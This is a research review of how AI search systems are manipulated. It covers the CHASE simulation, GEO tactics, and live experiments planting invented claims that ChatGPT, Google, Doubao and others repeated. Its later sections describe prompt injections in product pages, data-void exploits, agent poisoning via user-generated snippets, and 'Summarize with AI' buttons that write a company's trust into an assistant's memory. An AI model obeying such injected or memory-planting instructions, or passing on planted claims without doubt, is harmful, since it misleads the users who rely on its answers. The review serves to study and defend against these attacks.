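However, these correlations were low from the start. The highest, 0.202 for web questions, means closeness to the winners' profile explained about 4% of the variation in quality (measured by rank). By the end it explained less than 1%. For books, the profile was nearly useless even before any rewriting. CHASE shows a weak signal becoming weaker, so it gives little idea of how fast a strong one would decay.

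In retail, web questions and debate, most or all of the decline happened in the first five rounds. Alignment for news was higher at round 15 than at the start, so stopping the simulation there would have shown a decline in five subject areas instead of six.

A fall in alignment also doesn't prove that the top-ranked documents got worse. Gemini processes whole documents, and might still rank better ones higher for reasons that the five selected features don't capture.

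### Would any rewriting have done the same?

Gao and colleagues tested this with a *random-target* control, in which the same model rewrote documents towards randomly chosen features. In the main simulation, alignment fell by 0.047 for retail, 0.065 for debate and 0.104 for news. In the control, it rose by 0.001 for retail and 0.014 for debate, and fell by 0.036 for news. This suggests that rewriting towards the winners' features reduces alignment more than rewriting alone.

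The comparison is less convincing for debate than for retail, where both versions started with an alignment of about 0.1. In debate, alignment started at 0.009 in the control and 0.104 in the main simulation, although nobody had yet rewritten a document in either. Because the control's correlation started near zero, it had little room to fall. Another variant of the debate simulation started at 0.050, so the measure seems to vary a good deal between sets of runs.

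In a second, *no-rewrite* control, Gemini kept ranking the documents while their text stayed unchanged. Gao and colleagues report only that the documents remained as similar to one another as before, which is necessarily true if their text doesn't change. The alignment figures from these runs would have been more useful, because they would have shown how far alignment drifts when only the ranking and the choice of features vary.

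Alignment could also have fallen because rewriting corrupted the documents. Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared 3,472 rewrites with the versions they came from, and 93.0% passed every check. It found invented facts in 3.4%, missing citations in 2.3% and missing quotations in 2.1%. The pass rate rose from 90.3% in the first audited round to 96.4% in round 15, so rewriting errors did not become more common.

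But errors can accumulate even if the error rate doesn't rise. A document that never wins is rewritten nearly six times on average. If each rewrite has an independent 3.4% chance of adding an invented fact, about 18% of such documents will contain at least one by the end. The audit counts each invention only once, because a later rewrite that keeps it is faithful to the previous version.

Three people scored 60 of the documents. They agreed fairly well (0.72 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), and their scores correlated with Claude's at 0.58. Their scores also supported the direction of the changes in quality. That makes Claude a usable judge, though 60 documents across six subject areas are too few to confirm a 0.07 fall in a correlation. Claude saw only the query and the document, so its accuracy score is itself a proxy for accuracy.

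### Which kind of Goodhart effect is this?

CHASE is closest to the causal mechanism among the four that Manheim and Garrabrant describe. The writers copy features that are associated with winning but don't cause quality. For example, a careful writer may well divide a long text into clear sections, but adding sections to a careless text doesn't make it careful.

The simulation provides little evidence about the extremal mechanism, because its writers aim for the winners' average and have no reason to push a feature beyond the ordinary range the way a keyword stuffer does. It doesn't isolate the regressional mechanism either, since picking the top documents would produce that effect even if nobody rewrote any. The adversarial mechanism appears only in a mild form. The writers care about rank instead of quality, but they are told not to lie, they don't hide instructions in their pages, and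 they respond to each round without planning ahead or considering what competitors will do.

Publishers who do these things might weaken the signal faster. But CHASE's writers have much better information than real publishers do, because CHASE lets its writers learn the winners' features from complete rankings in every round. It also leaves out retrieval, so a rewrite can't stop the system from finding a page. One model plays each role, so other models might produce different results.

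The fixed ranker is probably the most important limitation, because a search company would change its ranker in response. *Mechanism Design for Generative Engines* (2026) models this as a repeated game in which suppliers rewrite their documents and a platform then updates its defences. The platform sees each document before and after the change and must infer whether the supplier improved it or gamed the system. The suppliers have an advantage because they can adapt directly to the platform's rules. The paper uses simulations to illustrate the risk that suppliers drift towards chasing citations and make the answers less trustworthy.

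*Welfare-Enhancing Mechanism Design for Agent Ecosystems* (2026) examines a purer case of gaming. Automated agents compete by writing short profiles of their websites, and an AI system uses the profiles to choose which sites may supply documents. The documents never change, so a better profile can't reflect a better document. This competition made outcomes worse overall, but they improved by about two points on the paper's welfare measure when the system considered what each site had delivered before.

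### Do the pages become alike?

The CHASE (Content Homogenization under rAnking Signal Exploitation) simulation produced very little homogenisation. Gao and colleagues measured the similarity between documents competing for the same query, on a scale where 1 means identical. Similarity rose by at most 0.014, for video games, and fell by 0.011 for retail products.

Pages have converged more in contests where writers can read the winning texts. In *Information Retrieval Meets Game Theory* (Raifer, Raiber and colleagues, 2017), 52 students competed for better course grades over eight rounds and 31 queries. After each round, they saw all the competing texts for their query in ranked order, but never learned the ranking rule.

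Students who lost at least four rounds in a row before winning provide the clearest evidence of copying. Their texts moved steadily closer to those of earlier winners on measures such as the proportion of query words used and the variety of vocabulary, whether they had started above or below the winners' scores. The pattern was regular enough that a program without access to the rule could often predict which of the previous losers would win next. It correctly labelled 87.8% of texts as winners or losers, compared with 75.3% for a program that labelled every text a loser.

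Raifer and colleagues also showed why copying the winner makes sense. Suppose a ranking rule has a single ideal number of mentions of clover, and a page scores lower the further it is from that number. If a page with two mentions loses to one with six, the ideal must be more than two, so one mention would be even worse. The losing page's writer doesn't know the ideal number, but should move towards six.

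This reasoning applies even if the top page doesn't deserve its rank. In *Driving the Herd*, Goren, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2021) report on contests among 100 students in which the organisers planted a text at the top of the ranking, whatever its score. For the query "barbados", one planted text was about the country's flag and another about its tourist attractions. The students' texts drifted towards the subject of the text planted in their contest. In other contests, the planted text used the query's words but was off-topic (for Barbados, it was about two pirates), and the students' texts became less relevant than in contests without a planted text. These contests lasted only five rounds. If a quirk in an AI system puts an odd page first, copying could spread the oddity to other pages in the same way.

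Mordo, Kordonsky and colleagues (2025), in *CSP*, replaced the students with small language models, using a simulator later published as LEMSS. Versions of Llama 3.1 or Gemma 2 competed over 30 queries for 30 rounds, with personas such as an English teacher or a professional editor to make them behave differently. Their texts grew more alike over time, and were more alike than those in a similar contest among students. When five copies of Gemma competed, about half of the texts were duplicates by the end.

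The model used to write the texts made the most difference, and the ranking function made little. Instructing the models not to copy kept more of the texts distinct but seemed to lower their quality and relevance slightly. Mordo and colleagues suggest this is because copying a highly ranked text also spreads its strengths. Human raters found that the top-ranked texts declined slightly in quality over the rounds, but still rated them above the students' texts.

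These contests probably exaggerate how fast real pages would converge, because every competitor in a contest was the same small model. The models also differed little from the students on one measure. In four-competitor contests, an average of 3.8 student texts were distinct, compared with 3.75 or 3.6 model texts, depending on the prompt.

CHASE probably found less convergence for three reasons. First, its writers received a few numerical targets instead of the winning text, so they had nothing to copy. Second, they had to keep their own facts, so descriptions of two headphones with different battery lives would still differ after any number of rewrites. Third, its similarity measure mostly reflects what a document is about, so pages could adopt the same layout without scoring as much more similar. In retail, the features that best identified winners at the end included the density of bold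 type, the number of paragraphs and the reading level.

Real publishers can work in either way. A publisher that follows general rules from a system such as AutoGEO is in much the same position as the writers in CHASE. It takes less effort to give a chatbot the page that an AI system cites and ask for something similar, and a publisher that does this is closer to the models in Mordo and colleagues' contests.

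A search system can discourage copying by showing varied results, since a near-duplicate of the top page then gains less. *Stability in Competitive Search with Results Diversification* (2026) cites evidence that this works, but its own analysis finds that more diverse results make the collection of pages less stable, because authors have more reason to keep changing their pages.

### Could publishers agree to stop?

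If optimisation leaves everyone where they started, publishers would save money by agreeing not to do it. *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines* (Hu, 2025) models when such restraint can last. It focuses on attacks such as hidden instructions that push a product up the rankings, but much of the reasoning also applies to milder gaming.

Two sellers of the same product share a market worth 1 in each period. An attack costs c and succeeds with probability p. A seller whose attack succeeds takes the whole market, unless the other's attack succeeds too. In that case they split a market worth only β, which is less than 1 because the AI system's answers have become worse and users trust them less. The average payoffs are

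- both refrain: 1/2 each
- one attacks: 1/2 + p/2 − c for the attacker and (1 − p)/2 for the other
- both attack: 1/2 − (1 − β)p²/2 − c each

With p = 0.5, c = 0.05 and β = 0.4, a lone attacker gets 0.70 and its victim gets 0.25. If both attack, each gets 0.375. The sellers face a prisoner's dilemma, because each does better by attacking whatever the other does, but both would do better if neither attacked than if both did.

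Restraint can still last if the sellers meet again and again, and each will respond to a first attack by attacking in every later period. Let δ be the value that a seller puts today on receiving 1 in the next period. Refraining forever is worth 0.5/(1 − δ), while attacking now is worth 0.70 + 0.375δ/(1 − δ). Refraining is at least as good if δ is at least 0.20/0.325, or about 0.62. In general, the condition is

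δ ≥ (p − 2c)/(p + (1 − β)p²)

A partial defence can encourage attacks. If attacks succeed 90% of the time, the threshold is 0.58, lower than at 50%, because mutual attacks would be so destructive that both sellers want to avoid them. Two sellers with a δ of 0.6 would therefore refrain at a success rate of 90% but attack if a new defence cut it to 50%. Cutting it to 30% would lower the threshold to 0.56, and they would refrain again. Hu also finds that a cap on the success rate may have no effect. In this example, an attacker profits most at a success rate of about 56%, so a cap of 60% wouldn't matter.

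Realistic values of c are probably much lower than 0.05. Hu cites experiments in which running the models for an attack cost between $15 and $450, and others in which attacks from an outside web page succeeded at most about 25% of the time. If a type of query brings in $10,000 of profit per period, c is 0.005 for a $50 attack. With p = 0.25 and β still at 0.4, the threshold rises to 0.83. Gaming that does little harm to the answers is even harder to deter, because a war would then do less damage. In CHASE, for instance, average quality barely fell. If β is 1, the threshold is 0.96.

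An established business may well value next month's profit at more than 96% of this month's, so restraint looks possible even then. But the model assumes that each seller can see whether the other attacked. Real publishers see only rankings, citations and visits, and Hu accepts that this makes restraint harder to sustain. A garden centre that loses its citation can't easily tell whether a competitor cheated, wrote a better page or got lucky in that run.

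## Can invented claims get into the answers of deployed AI search systems?

The writers in the CHASE simulation had to keep to the facts they were given, but a publisher on the real web can make up a weedkiller, a laboratory or a prize. A made-up claim reaches the users of an AI search system only if the system finds the page and the model uses what it finds there. The first experiments tested only whether the model would use the claim. In 2026, a journalist and two research groups tested both steps by putting harmless made-up claims on the live web, and deployed systems often repeated them.

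### Tests that skipped the search

In *Ranking Manipulation for Conversational Search Engines*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied shopping recommendations. They collected manufacturers' pages for 50 kinds of product, with eight brands of each. For each kind, they gave a model all eight pages, asked for a recommendation, and recorded the order in which the answer mentioned the products. The first product mentioned scored 8, the next 7, and so on.

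They then added a short *prompt injection* to the page of a product that usually scored low. A prompt injection is text in a document that a model may treat as an instruction. Another language model wrote the injection and repeatedly revised it based on how earlier versions had performed. These attacks reliably moved low-ranked products up, and they also worked on Perplexity models connected to the web.

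Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024), in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, attacked live products, including Bing's AI search and Perplexity. Their attack made Bing 2.5 times as likely to recommend the target camera when asked for one. When several attackers targeted the same system, all of them lost visibility, which is the prisoner's dilemma that Hu later modelled.

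Neither study shows how often a stranger's page would reach the model. Pfrommer and colleagues assumed that the system had already retrieved the altered page, and Nestaas and colleagues had the products look up content that the researchers controlled. Pfrommer and colleagues found preliminary evidence that their added text barely changed how a search based on meaning would represent the page. A page that already ranks well might therefore keep its ranking after an attack, but a new page would first have to gain one.

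### The hot dog champion

In February 2026, the BBC technology reporter Thomas Germain tested whether AI search systems would repeat invented claims by publishing a made-up article on a personal website that got little traffic. The article ranked technology journalists by how many hot dogs they could eat and put Germain first, with 7.5 hot dogs at a South Dakota contest that never took place. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain says that within 24 hours Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking to anyone who asked about it. Anthropic's Claude did not. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* leaves open whether Claude was more discerning or just slower to pick up the page.

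The answers changed once the story was public. Gizmodo's query returned a Google AI Overview stating that no prominent technology journalists were known for competitive hot dog eating. ChatGPT first gave a hypothetical ranking of other reporters and, after more questions, attributed the claim to a single misleading or humorous source. Germain had also written about traffic police who were good at hula-hooping. A Scientific American interviewer searched for them during the conversation, and an AI Overview named two officers who don't exist.

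Katie Notopoulos, a reporter at Business Insider, then tried to take the hot dog title with an article about a later contest in Paris, but the AI system kept naming Germain. Germain's main explanation is that other pages had mentioned the first contest by then, including the BBC's own report, which repeated the claim to debunk it. If that is right, the system gave weight to how widely a claim appeared without properly checking whether the pages endorsed it. This explanation is a guess about one failed attempt, but it suggests that the first false claim on a topic may be easier to get into AI answers than a second one that contradicts it.

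### Well-known sites, unknown authors

Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) at Fudan University in Shanghai ran a much larger test, reported in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*. It covered ten AI search systems: ChatGPT, Google's AI search, Perplexity, Grok and six Chinese ones.

The researchers first checked which sites the systems cite. In March 2026 they put the same 120 questions to each system, covering products, technical details, news and opinions, and collected 17,211 citations of 6,356 sites. The citations were concentrated, but much more in some systems than in others. The 20 most-cited sites received 20.5% of DeepSeek's citations and 70.8% of those from Wenxin, Baidu's assistant. Wenxin gave 24.4% of its citations to sites owned by Baidu, almost 14 times the share those sites received from the other systems. Reddit was the most-cited site for both Google's AI search and Grok,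 and YouTube was the most-cited for Perplexity.

On average, ordinary users could publish on about eight of the ten sites that a system cited most. Liu and colleagues tried to open accounts and post harmless text on 22 publishing platforms. Both steps had low or moderate barriers on 15 of the platforms, and 18 published posts within minutes or without visible review.

Broadcasters and manufacturers also use YouTube, so amateurs didn't necessarily write most of the cited pages. But it is hard to tell from the name of such a site who wrote a particular page. Web search had the same weakness when spammers left links in the comments of respectable blogs.

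### A week on ten systems

In April, Liu and colleagues selected the most-cited site on which they could publish for each AI system. This gave them nine platforms, and they published an article on each of three topics on every platform, 27 in total. The first topic was the "Cactus Gravity Protocol", an invented engineering method that supposedly reduced bubble formation in fuel tanks by 94.7%. The second was an invented keyboard. The third was a real question, whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years, to which the articles added a made-up statistic from a made-up research firm.

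Each article contained names and numbers that had appeared nowhere else, so the researchers could recognise them in an answer. They asked every system five questions about each topic every day for a week.

Eight of the ten systems cited an article about the invented protocol; DeepSeek and Qwen did not. Over the whole week and all three topics, 17.5% of 1,004 answers cited a planted article and 7.5% repeated one of the invented details. Liu and colleagues emphasize higher figures, which count only the answers from the day a system first cited an article on the topic. Those figures leave out the systems that never cited one, so the table shows both. The whole-week figures are calculated from their counts, assuming the 1,004 answers were split evenly between the topics.

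| | Systems that cited an article | Answers citing one, whole week | Answers citing one, from first citation | Answers repeating an invented detail, from first citation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented protocol | 8 of 10 | about 39% | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Invented keyboard | 3 of 10 | about 9% | 36.4% | 4.7% |
| Future of junior programmers | 3 of 10 | about 5% | 18.8% | 3.5% |

Even for the protocol, the assistants sometimes cited the articles without repeating the invented claims. From its first citation onward, Perplexity cited the articles in 37% of its answers but never repeated an invented detail. ChatGPT cited them in 35% and repeated a detail in 10%. Doubao, an assistant from ByteDance, repeated one in 66%.

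To see whether the result depended on one odd topic, the researchers invented ten more, including a midnight soy milk stall and a temporary bookstore. They published three posts about each and again tracked the answers for a week. Of 2,100 answers, 32.4% cited a planted post and 28.8% repeated an invented detail. Nine of the ten topics were cited, at rates between 22% and 58%. The tenth, a scented storage box, never appeared, apparently because the systems misread its name or rewrote it into something else. The posts were on the three platforms that had worked best in the first experiment, so the 32.4% is closer to what a well-informed publisher might achieve on a topic with no competing content than to the result for an average post.

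DeepSeek did not cite a planted page in either experiment. It also spread its citations most widely, which may have made it less dependent on the platforms the researchers used. Or its search may be better at excluding planted pages.

The choice of platform seemed to matter more than the number of posts. Liu and colleagues wrote five matched pairs of articles about little-known travel destinations, and published one of each pair on a platform that AI systems often cited and the other on one they rarely or never cited. The article on the often-cited platform appeared first every time. The most successful of the other platforms needed 20 posts before anything appeared, and 40 posts on a self-hosted blog earned no citations within a week. In a further test, citations rose from 24 for a topic with one post to 128 for a topic with 20 posts on the same platform. Each number of posts was tested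 on a different invented topic, so differences between the topics may explain some of the increase.

The researchers deleted all 27 articles after 11 days, but Doubao was still citing the ones about the protocol four days later, on the last day of the experiment.

Finally, they paid a commercial service $14 to publicise an invented imaging technique. The seller had 13 posts online within 28 minutes of confirming the payment. An hour later, Doubao cited one of them and repeated invented details that had been absent from its earlier answers. The buyer needed no technical skill, but one successful purchase on one system isn't enough to estimate how often such services work.

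### When only one page has an answer

A *data void* is a search topic on which little or no reliable content exists. Michael Golebiewski and danah boyd described the problem for ordinary search engines. In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) give the example of a parent who asks an AI system whether a supplement called Ulvexa is safe for children. If the person who made up the name also wrote every page about it, the search can return only that person's pages. Search engines rank pages against one another, so the only page on a topic comes first however bad it is.

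Working at New York University Abu Dhabi, Guerra and colleagues created 56 data voids in business, health, law, politics and technology, and published one page for each. They used five kinds of void that Golebiewski and boyd had identified:

- a false detail attached to a recent event, such as the claim that small aircraft at the Singapore Airshow are always red
- a newly coined term, such as "algorithmic sanctuary zones"
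- an old term with a new meaning
- an unfamiliar name for something familiar, such as "dual proof login shielding" for two-factor authentication
- a conspiracy theory, such as one about governments using 5G towers to push people into the countryside.

The researchers asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about each page's subject in neutral, excited and sceptical tones, which gave 504 answers. The relevant page appeared in 31% of them. Nearly all of these cited the page, while a few used its content without a link or only listed it as a source.

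Where the page was hosted made the biggest difference. Across the three models, pages on a site more than six years old got into 56% of answers. Pages on new sites that the researchers had submitted to Google got into 29%, and pages on unsubmitted new sites never appeared. The overall figure of 31% therefore depends on how many pages the researchers put on each kind of site. The gap between the older site and the submitted new sites was largest for Gemini, at 78% against 14%. With ChatGPT, the older site had no advantage (38% against 43%). This might help explain why Germain's existing website fooled Google so quickly while 40 posts on the Fudan researchers' blog had no effect, but the tests also differed in other ways.

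Most of the pages contained statistics, references, technical terms, a summary and safety advice, which Guerra and colleagues had found to be associated with retrieval or citation in a separate analysis of ChatGPT. These features made no detectable difference in the data voids. Only ten pages lacked them, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect, though it ruled out a doubling of the odds. The result makes sense because such features help a page beat its competitors. A page that fills a data void has almost no competitors, so its writer doesn't need to add them.

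An AI system can still handle a void well by telling the user that its only source is one unconfirmed page. But of the 149 answers that cited or used a planted page, only 40 (26.8%) contained any warning or expression of doubt. The other 109, or about 22% of all 504 answers, passed on the material without either.

Asking sceptically helped a little. ChatGPT added a warning to 54% of the affected answers to sceptical questions and 21% of those to neutral ones. For Gemini, the figures were 29% and 6%. Each percentage is based on fewer than 20 answers. Neither a sceptical tone nor switching among the three models reliably kept the planted page out of the answer. Using more of the page's vocabulary in the question raised the rate at which the page appeared from 29–32% to 38–39%, depending on the model. A person who had heard more of the false story would therefore be somewhat more likely to find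 it confirmed.

All of these questions mentioned the invented term or claim. Guerra and colleagues assume that the user has already met it somewhere, perhaps in a parents' forum, and wants to check it. Their results do not show that Ulvexa would turn up for a parent who simply asked which supplements are safe. But checking an unfamiliar claim is an important use of a search engine, and it is the situation in which these systems were misled. (They also cite work by Alyukov and colleagues, who attribute the appearance of Kremlin-linked websites in chatbots' answers to data voids.)

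### Thirteen words on a popular page

To promote an invented restaurant to people who have never heard of it, an attacker has to target a topic that already has plenty of sources. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) tested this on topics such as antivirus software, dating apps and Mexican food in Austin. They studied *deep-research agents*, AI systems that run many searches on a question and write a long report with citations.

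Running many searches may not protect an agent from a bad page, because the same few pages can keep coming back. The Cornell Tech researchers put 176 questions on 11 topics to three openly available systems, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. User-generated pages, from sites such as Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia, made up 17–23% of what the agents retrieved. In at least ten of the 11 topics, each system retrieved the same user-generated page for more than one question. OmniThink retrieved one YouTube video for 11 differently worded questions about which product to buy.

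Zhang and colleagues inserted invented claims using software that sat between the agent and the search engine, so they didn't post anything false online. When the search results included a chosen page, the software extended that page's snippet with about 13 words recommending an invented product or business. Otherwise, the agent saw the results unchanged. In one run, a Co-STORM report on Mexican restaurants near Austin listed several real ones and then, citing Reddit, described Sol Azteca, which does not exist, as "highly recommended".

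With one altered page per topic, the search returned that page in 57–76% of runs, depending on the system. When it did, the final report named the invented product or business 38–51% of the time. Across all runs, 22–37% of reports named it. The paper's abstract presents the 38–51% range as a citation rate, but its detailed results give 60–100% for citations of the altered page.

The false recommendation still influenced reports when it was surrounded by much more text. In another test, the researchers added about 130 words to the end of full Reddit threads, altering up to three pages per topic. The addition made up less than 4% of everything the agent retrieved, but when the search returned an altered thread, 30–53% of reports named the invented item.

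The attack's success depended heavily on the subject. After the agent had seen the altered page, between 45% and 100% of reports named an invented roadside assistance company, but no more than 30% named an invented cryptocurrency, and none of STORM's did. Zhang and colleagues suspect that models are less likely to accept claims about unknown coins. The attack was not feasible for questions about weight-loss supplements, because the searches hardly ever returned the same user-generated page twice. However, in a later test using 460 questions from online communities about supplements whose benefits are poorly established, 10% of Co-STORM's reports named a compound that does not exist.

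The researchers couldn't run the attack on the deep-research products of OpenAI and Google. Those products search from the companies' own servers, where outsiders can't intercept the results, so a test would have required posting false content on the real web, which the researchers considered unethical. In their count of the products' citations, user-generated pages made up 12.1% of Gemini's citations but only 0.4% of OpenAI's (three of 748). OpenAI's agent may therefore be much less exposed, unless it reads such pages without citing them.

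Two other features of the experiment limit what it shows about current products. All three systems wrote their reports with GPT-4o-mini, a small model that was old by 2026, and a stronger model might be harder to fool. The emulation also assumes that a false comment would survive moderation and reach the search engine's index. On the other hand, the researchers placed their text at the end of each page, where a model is least likely to use it.

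### Does it work only because nobody disagrees?

The main objection to the live tests is that no other sources contradicted their invented claims. Nobody had disputed the Cactus Gravity Protocol, for example, because it was unknown. Success with such a topic doesn't show that a publisher could get an AI system to say that a common weedkiller is harmless to dogs when vets and regulators have written about its dangers.

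In the Fudan experiment, planted articles reached about 39% of answers on the invented protocol and about 5% on the future of junior programmers, a question that many people had already discussed. Liu and colleagues don't attribute the whole gap to existing coverage, because the topics also differed in other ways, including the kind of question asked. The result for the invented keyboard supports their caution. It was as unknown as the protocol, but the articles about it reached only about 9% of answers. Some of the questions about the keyboard asked for comparisons or buying advice, which probably brought in pages about real keyboards.

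The findings still matter despite this objection, because every new supplement, investment scheme and company starts out as a data void, and its seller often writes the first pages about it. News events create voids too, because people search before reporters have established the facts. In the Abu Dhabi experiment, false details about recent events had the highest odds of success among the five kinds of void. With one exception, the researchers chose harmless events such as trade fairs, so the result may not apply to a shooting or a war.

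The Cornell Tech experiment partly answers the objection, because restaurants and antivirus programs have many competing sources. But the agent only had to add an invented item to a list. No page about Mexican food in Austin says that Sol Azteca doesn't exist, so the agent could include it without contradicting anything it had read. Making a system assert something that its other sources deny is harder, and there is little evidence on it.

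The limited evidence mostly suggests that such claims are less likely to get into answers. Of the 85 answers about junior programmers that came after a system's first citation, only three repeated an invented detail. Among the data voids, conspiracy theories were the least likely to get into answers, which Guerra and colleagues tentatively attributed to safeguards that such questions may trigger. One of their pages attached an invented claim to the Jeffrey Epstein case, which the press had covered heavily, and the claim got into one of nine answers. Nine answers are too few to separate the effect of press coverage from chance. Notopoulos's attempt to overturn the hot dog ranking also failed, although the established claim in that case was false too.

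Researchers have good reason not to test this more directly, since the false claims could mislead people. Liu and colleagues excluded medical, financial and political topics from their experiments to avoid this, and successful false claims on these topics would be among the most harmful. Guerra and colleagues add that a fair comparison would have to keep the topic as constant as possible while varying how much reliable information is available about it. This control is needed because some inventions in their data did much better than others for reasons they could not identify, even after they accounted for the type of void, the subject area, the hosting, the model and the wording.

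## How widely is web content already being made for AI systems?

The people who planted invented claims in these tests were experimenting, but others write for AI systems to sell something or spread propaganda. Their number is hard to estimate because readers can seldom tell from a page why someone wrote it. For example, a garden centre that adds a list of questions and answers may be writing for language models or just for its customers. Estimates therefore rest on indirect evidence, much of it from companies that sell visibility services.

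### What the GEO trade sells

Brands, marketing agencies and public relations teams pay for generative engine optimization (GEO), according to Rijo's *Explaining GEO* (2026). Some of the work changes a page's text, for example by adding statistics and quotations. Some of it is technical, such as letting AI companies' crawlers access a site. The rest takes place on other websites, where agencies try to win coverage, reviews and listings that an AI system might retrieve.

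A small analysis by the consultant Suganthan Mohanadasan suggests why companies want to be known elsewhere. In 21 of the 27 ChatGPT conversations examined, the first search named a brand that the user hadn't mentioned. Brands named in ChatGPT's searches appeared in the answer 68.9% of the time, compared with 2.1% for brands that it retrieved without naming them in a search. ChatGPT probably names brands it already favours, so the searches may not be why those brands appeared in the answer.

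Profound, Peec AI and Semrush also sell tools that ask AI systems a fixed set of questions and record how often the answers mention or cite a client. HubSpot, a marketing software company, charges $50 a month for a tool that also scores how favourable the answers are, from −100 to +100.

These numbers are less precise than they look. Suppose a tracker asks 100 questions once each, and an AI system has a 10% chance of citing the client in each answer. The measured rate will usually fall between 5% and 15%, so a client's measured visibility could double from one month to the next by luck alone. Results also depend on which product is tested. Semrush counted 15.4 sources per ChatGPT response, whereas Chen and Koudas, who used the developer version, counted about three. Digiday's *Media Briefing* describes the tools as inconsistent and hard to compare. Microsoft's Bing is better placed to measure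 citations because it can count them in its own systems' answers, and in February 2026 it began showing website owners those counts.

There is no comparably solid figure for the size of the trade. In May 2025 two partners at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz argued that GEO was rewriting the rules of search and cited the SEO market, worth more than $80 billion. That figure gives some idea of how much money might move to GEO, but doesn't show how much has. Spending on the two would be difficult to separate anyway, because a clearer page or a good review can help with both.

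### Lists, forum posts and bulk pages

ChatGPT's searches give companies a reason to publish "best of" lists. Tomek Rudzki of Peec AI studied 5 million queries written by AI systems in April 2026 and found that ChatGPT added the word "best" to about 15% of its queries. A page called "The best lawn-care companies of 2026" matches such a query well, and the company that writes it can put itself first. Germain's hot dog ranking was a list of this kind.

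The clearest commercial cases are the software companies that published lists ranking their own products first. Several of these companies lost search visibility in January 2026. The cases show that established businesses use the tactic, but not how common it is or how often AI answers cite the lists.

GetCited, whose author sells article placements, examined 106,758 citations and found that 86% of AI answers to best-product questions cited a commercial source (Rijo, 2026, *86% of AI best-product answers cite a commercial source, GetCited finds*). The leading sites were TechRadar and Forbes Advisor, which review other companies' products and earn affiliate commissions. Only 25.4% of the cited pages disclosed affiliate or paid ties. If both percentages count the same kind of page, they are consistent, because an answer that cited seven of these pages at random would include at least one such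 page about 87% of the time. The 25.4% is also close to the 29% of Google results with affiliate links that Bevendorff and colleagues found for product reviews in 2022–23. The definitions differ, but these figures give little sign that AI answers rely on commercial reviews much more than ordinary search did.

Paid or disguised forum posts are harder to count, because a successful one looks like an ordinary user's opinion. Lily Ray described spammers moving to Reddit and LinkedIn after Google began to favour user-generated content, and the Fudan team's $14 purchase shows that anyone can order posts written for AI systems. Both are evidence of a supply, but neither shows how common these posts are. Counting removed posts would miss the ones most likely to influence an answer, because moderators remove the clumsiest posts first.

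DoubleVerify, a company that measures online advertising, counted requests for adverts from low-quality AI-generated pages, which are produced in bulk. A page typically sends such a request each time it loads and has an advertising space to fill. *AI slop websites rise fivefold with GEO optimization*, an Axios article by Flynn and Fischer (2026), reports that these requests rose from 184 million in January 2026 to 834 million in September, a 4.5-fold increase, or about 21% a month.

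The number of such sites also rose more than fivefold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, while traffic to them quadrupled. The growth in traffic came from the increase in sites, since average traffic per site fell by about a fifth.

The figures depend on how DoubleVerify decides that a site is low-quality and AI-generated, and the company has an interest in the problem because advertisers pay it to help them avoid bad pages. More importantly, the figures count advert requests rather than citations, and requests can rise because a site puts more adverts on each page or because bots visit it. A site funded by adverts also needs visits, which AI answers rarely send. Flynn and Fischer connect the growth to competition over what chatbots recommend, but the low cost of generating text would make it profitable to run more of these sites even if no AI system ever cited them.

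### Buttons that write to an assistant's memory

Some companies try to influence the assistant directly, a practice Microsoft (2026) calls *AI recommendation poisoning*. They add a button labelled "Summarize with AI" to their website. The button's link opens an assistant such as Copilot or ChatGPT with a prompt already filled in. The prompt includes a request to summarize the page and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant stores this instruction in its memory, it may treat it as the user's own preference in later conversations.

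Over 60 days, Microsoft's security researchers reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies. All the companies were real businesses, in fields including finance, health and law, and one sold security products. Most of the examples Microsoft prints are instructions to remember a site as an authority or a source to cite. The most aggressive put a whole sales pitch into the assistant's memory. The senders needed little skill, because a free software package called CiteMET supplies ready-made buttons. Its promoters describe such tools as an "SEO growth hack for LLMs".

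Microsoft counted attempts and doesn't report how many changed an assistant's later advice. It says the results varied between assistants and over time, and that several previously reported tricks no longer worked on Copilot. Microsoft's suggestion that the technique is already widespread seems too strong. Thirty-one companies is few for a firm that scans so much email, though an email search would miss buttons that nobody had emailed a link to.

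The tactic is unusual because it changes how the system judges a page for one user, rather than raising a ranking signal. The page itself can stay the same. Each victim has to click, which limits the damage, but the bias is hard for outsiders to detect because an auditor who asked the same question from a fresh account would see nothing wrong. A company could also gain more trust than it asked for. Microsoft points out that many of these sites have comment sections, and an assistant that trusts the site may also trust what strangers write there.

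### Publishers that sell their prominence

News publishers have names that AI systems already retrieve, an advantage smaller companies want. At an advertising festival in June 2026, Time's chief operating officer, Mark Howard, explained how the magazine was selling this advantage. People who visit Time's website see the normal pages, while AI companies' bots get stripped-down text versions. Ponsford (2026) reports in *Time and Axios turn AI prominence into advertising revenue*, an article for the trade magazine Press Gazette, that Time produces sponsored content for brands and routes it to the versions for bots. Howard said Time was also working on a product that would never appear on the public web and would be "just marketing to the bots".

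Time formats these adverts as frequently asked questions and labels them as sponsored, according to Digiday. On an ordinary page, readers can see from such a label who paid for the text. Someone reading an AI answer would learn who paid only if the model included the label, and would not find the advert on the version of the page that people see.

It is unclear whether the product works. Howard pointed to high bot activity on Time's site, which shows that AI systems fetch its pages but not that they repeat its adverts. One media buyer told Digiday that the adverts were worth testing if they showed up in AI answers, while others called the idea magical thinking. Demand seems modest so far, since Howard mentioned about half a dozen enquiries.

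Time's competitors include Future, the publisher of TechRadar, which launched a service called Optic in February to help advertisers benefit from its brands' prominence in AI answers. Axios, whose reporters covered the rise of low-quality sites, is also pitching its visibility in AI answers to advertisers. Its chief revenue officer, Jacquelyn Cameron, said that AI systems often take only the top 30% of an article, which suits a publication that puts the main news first.

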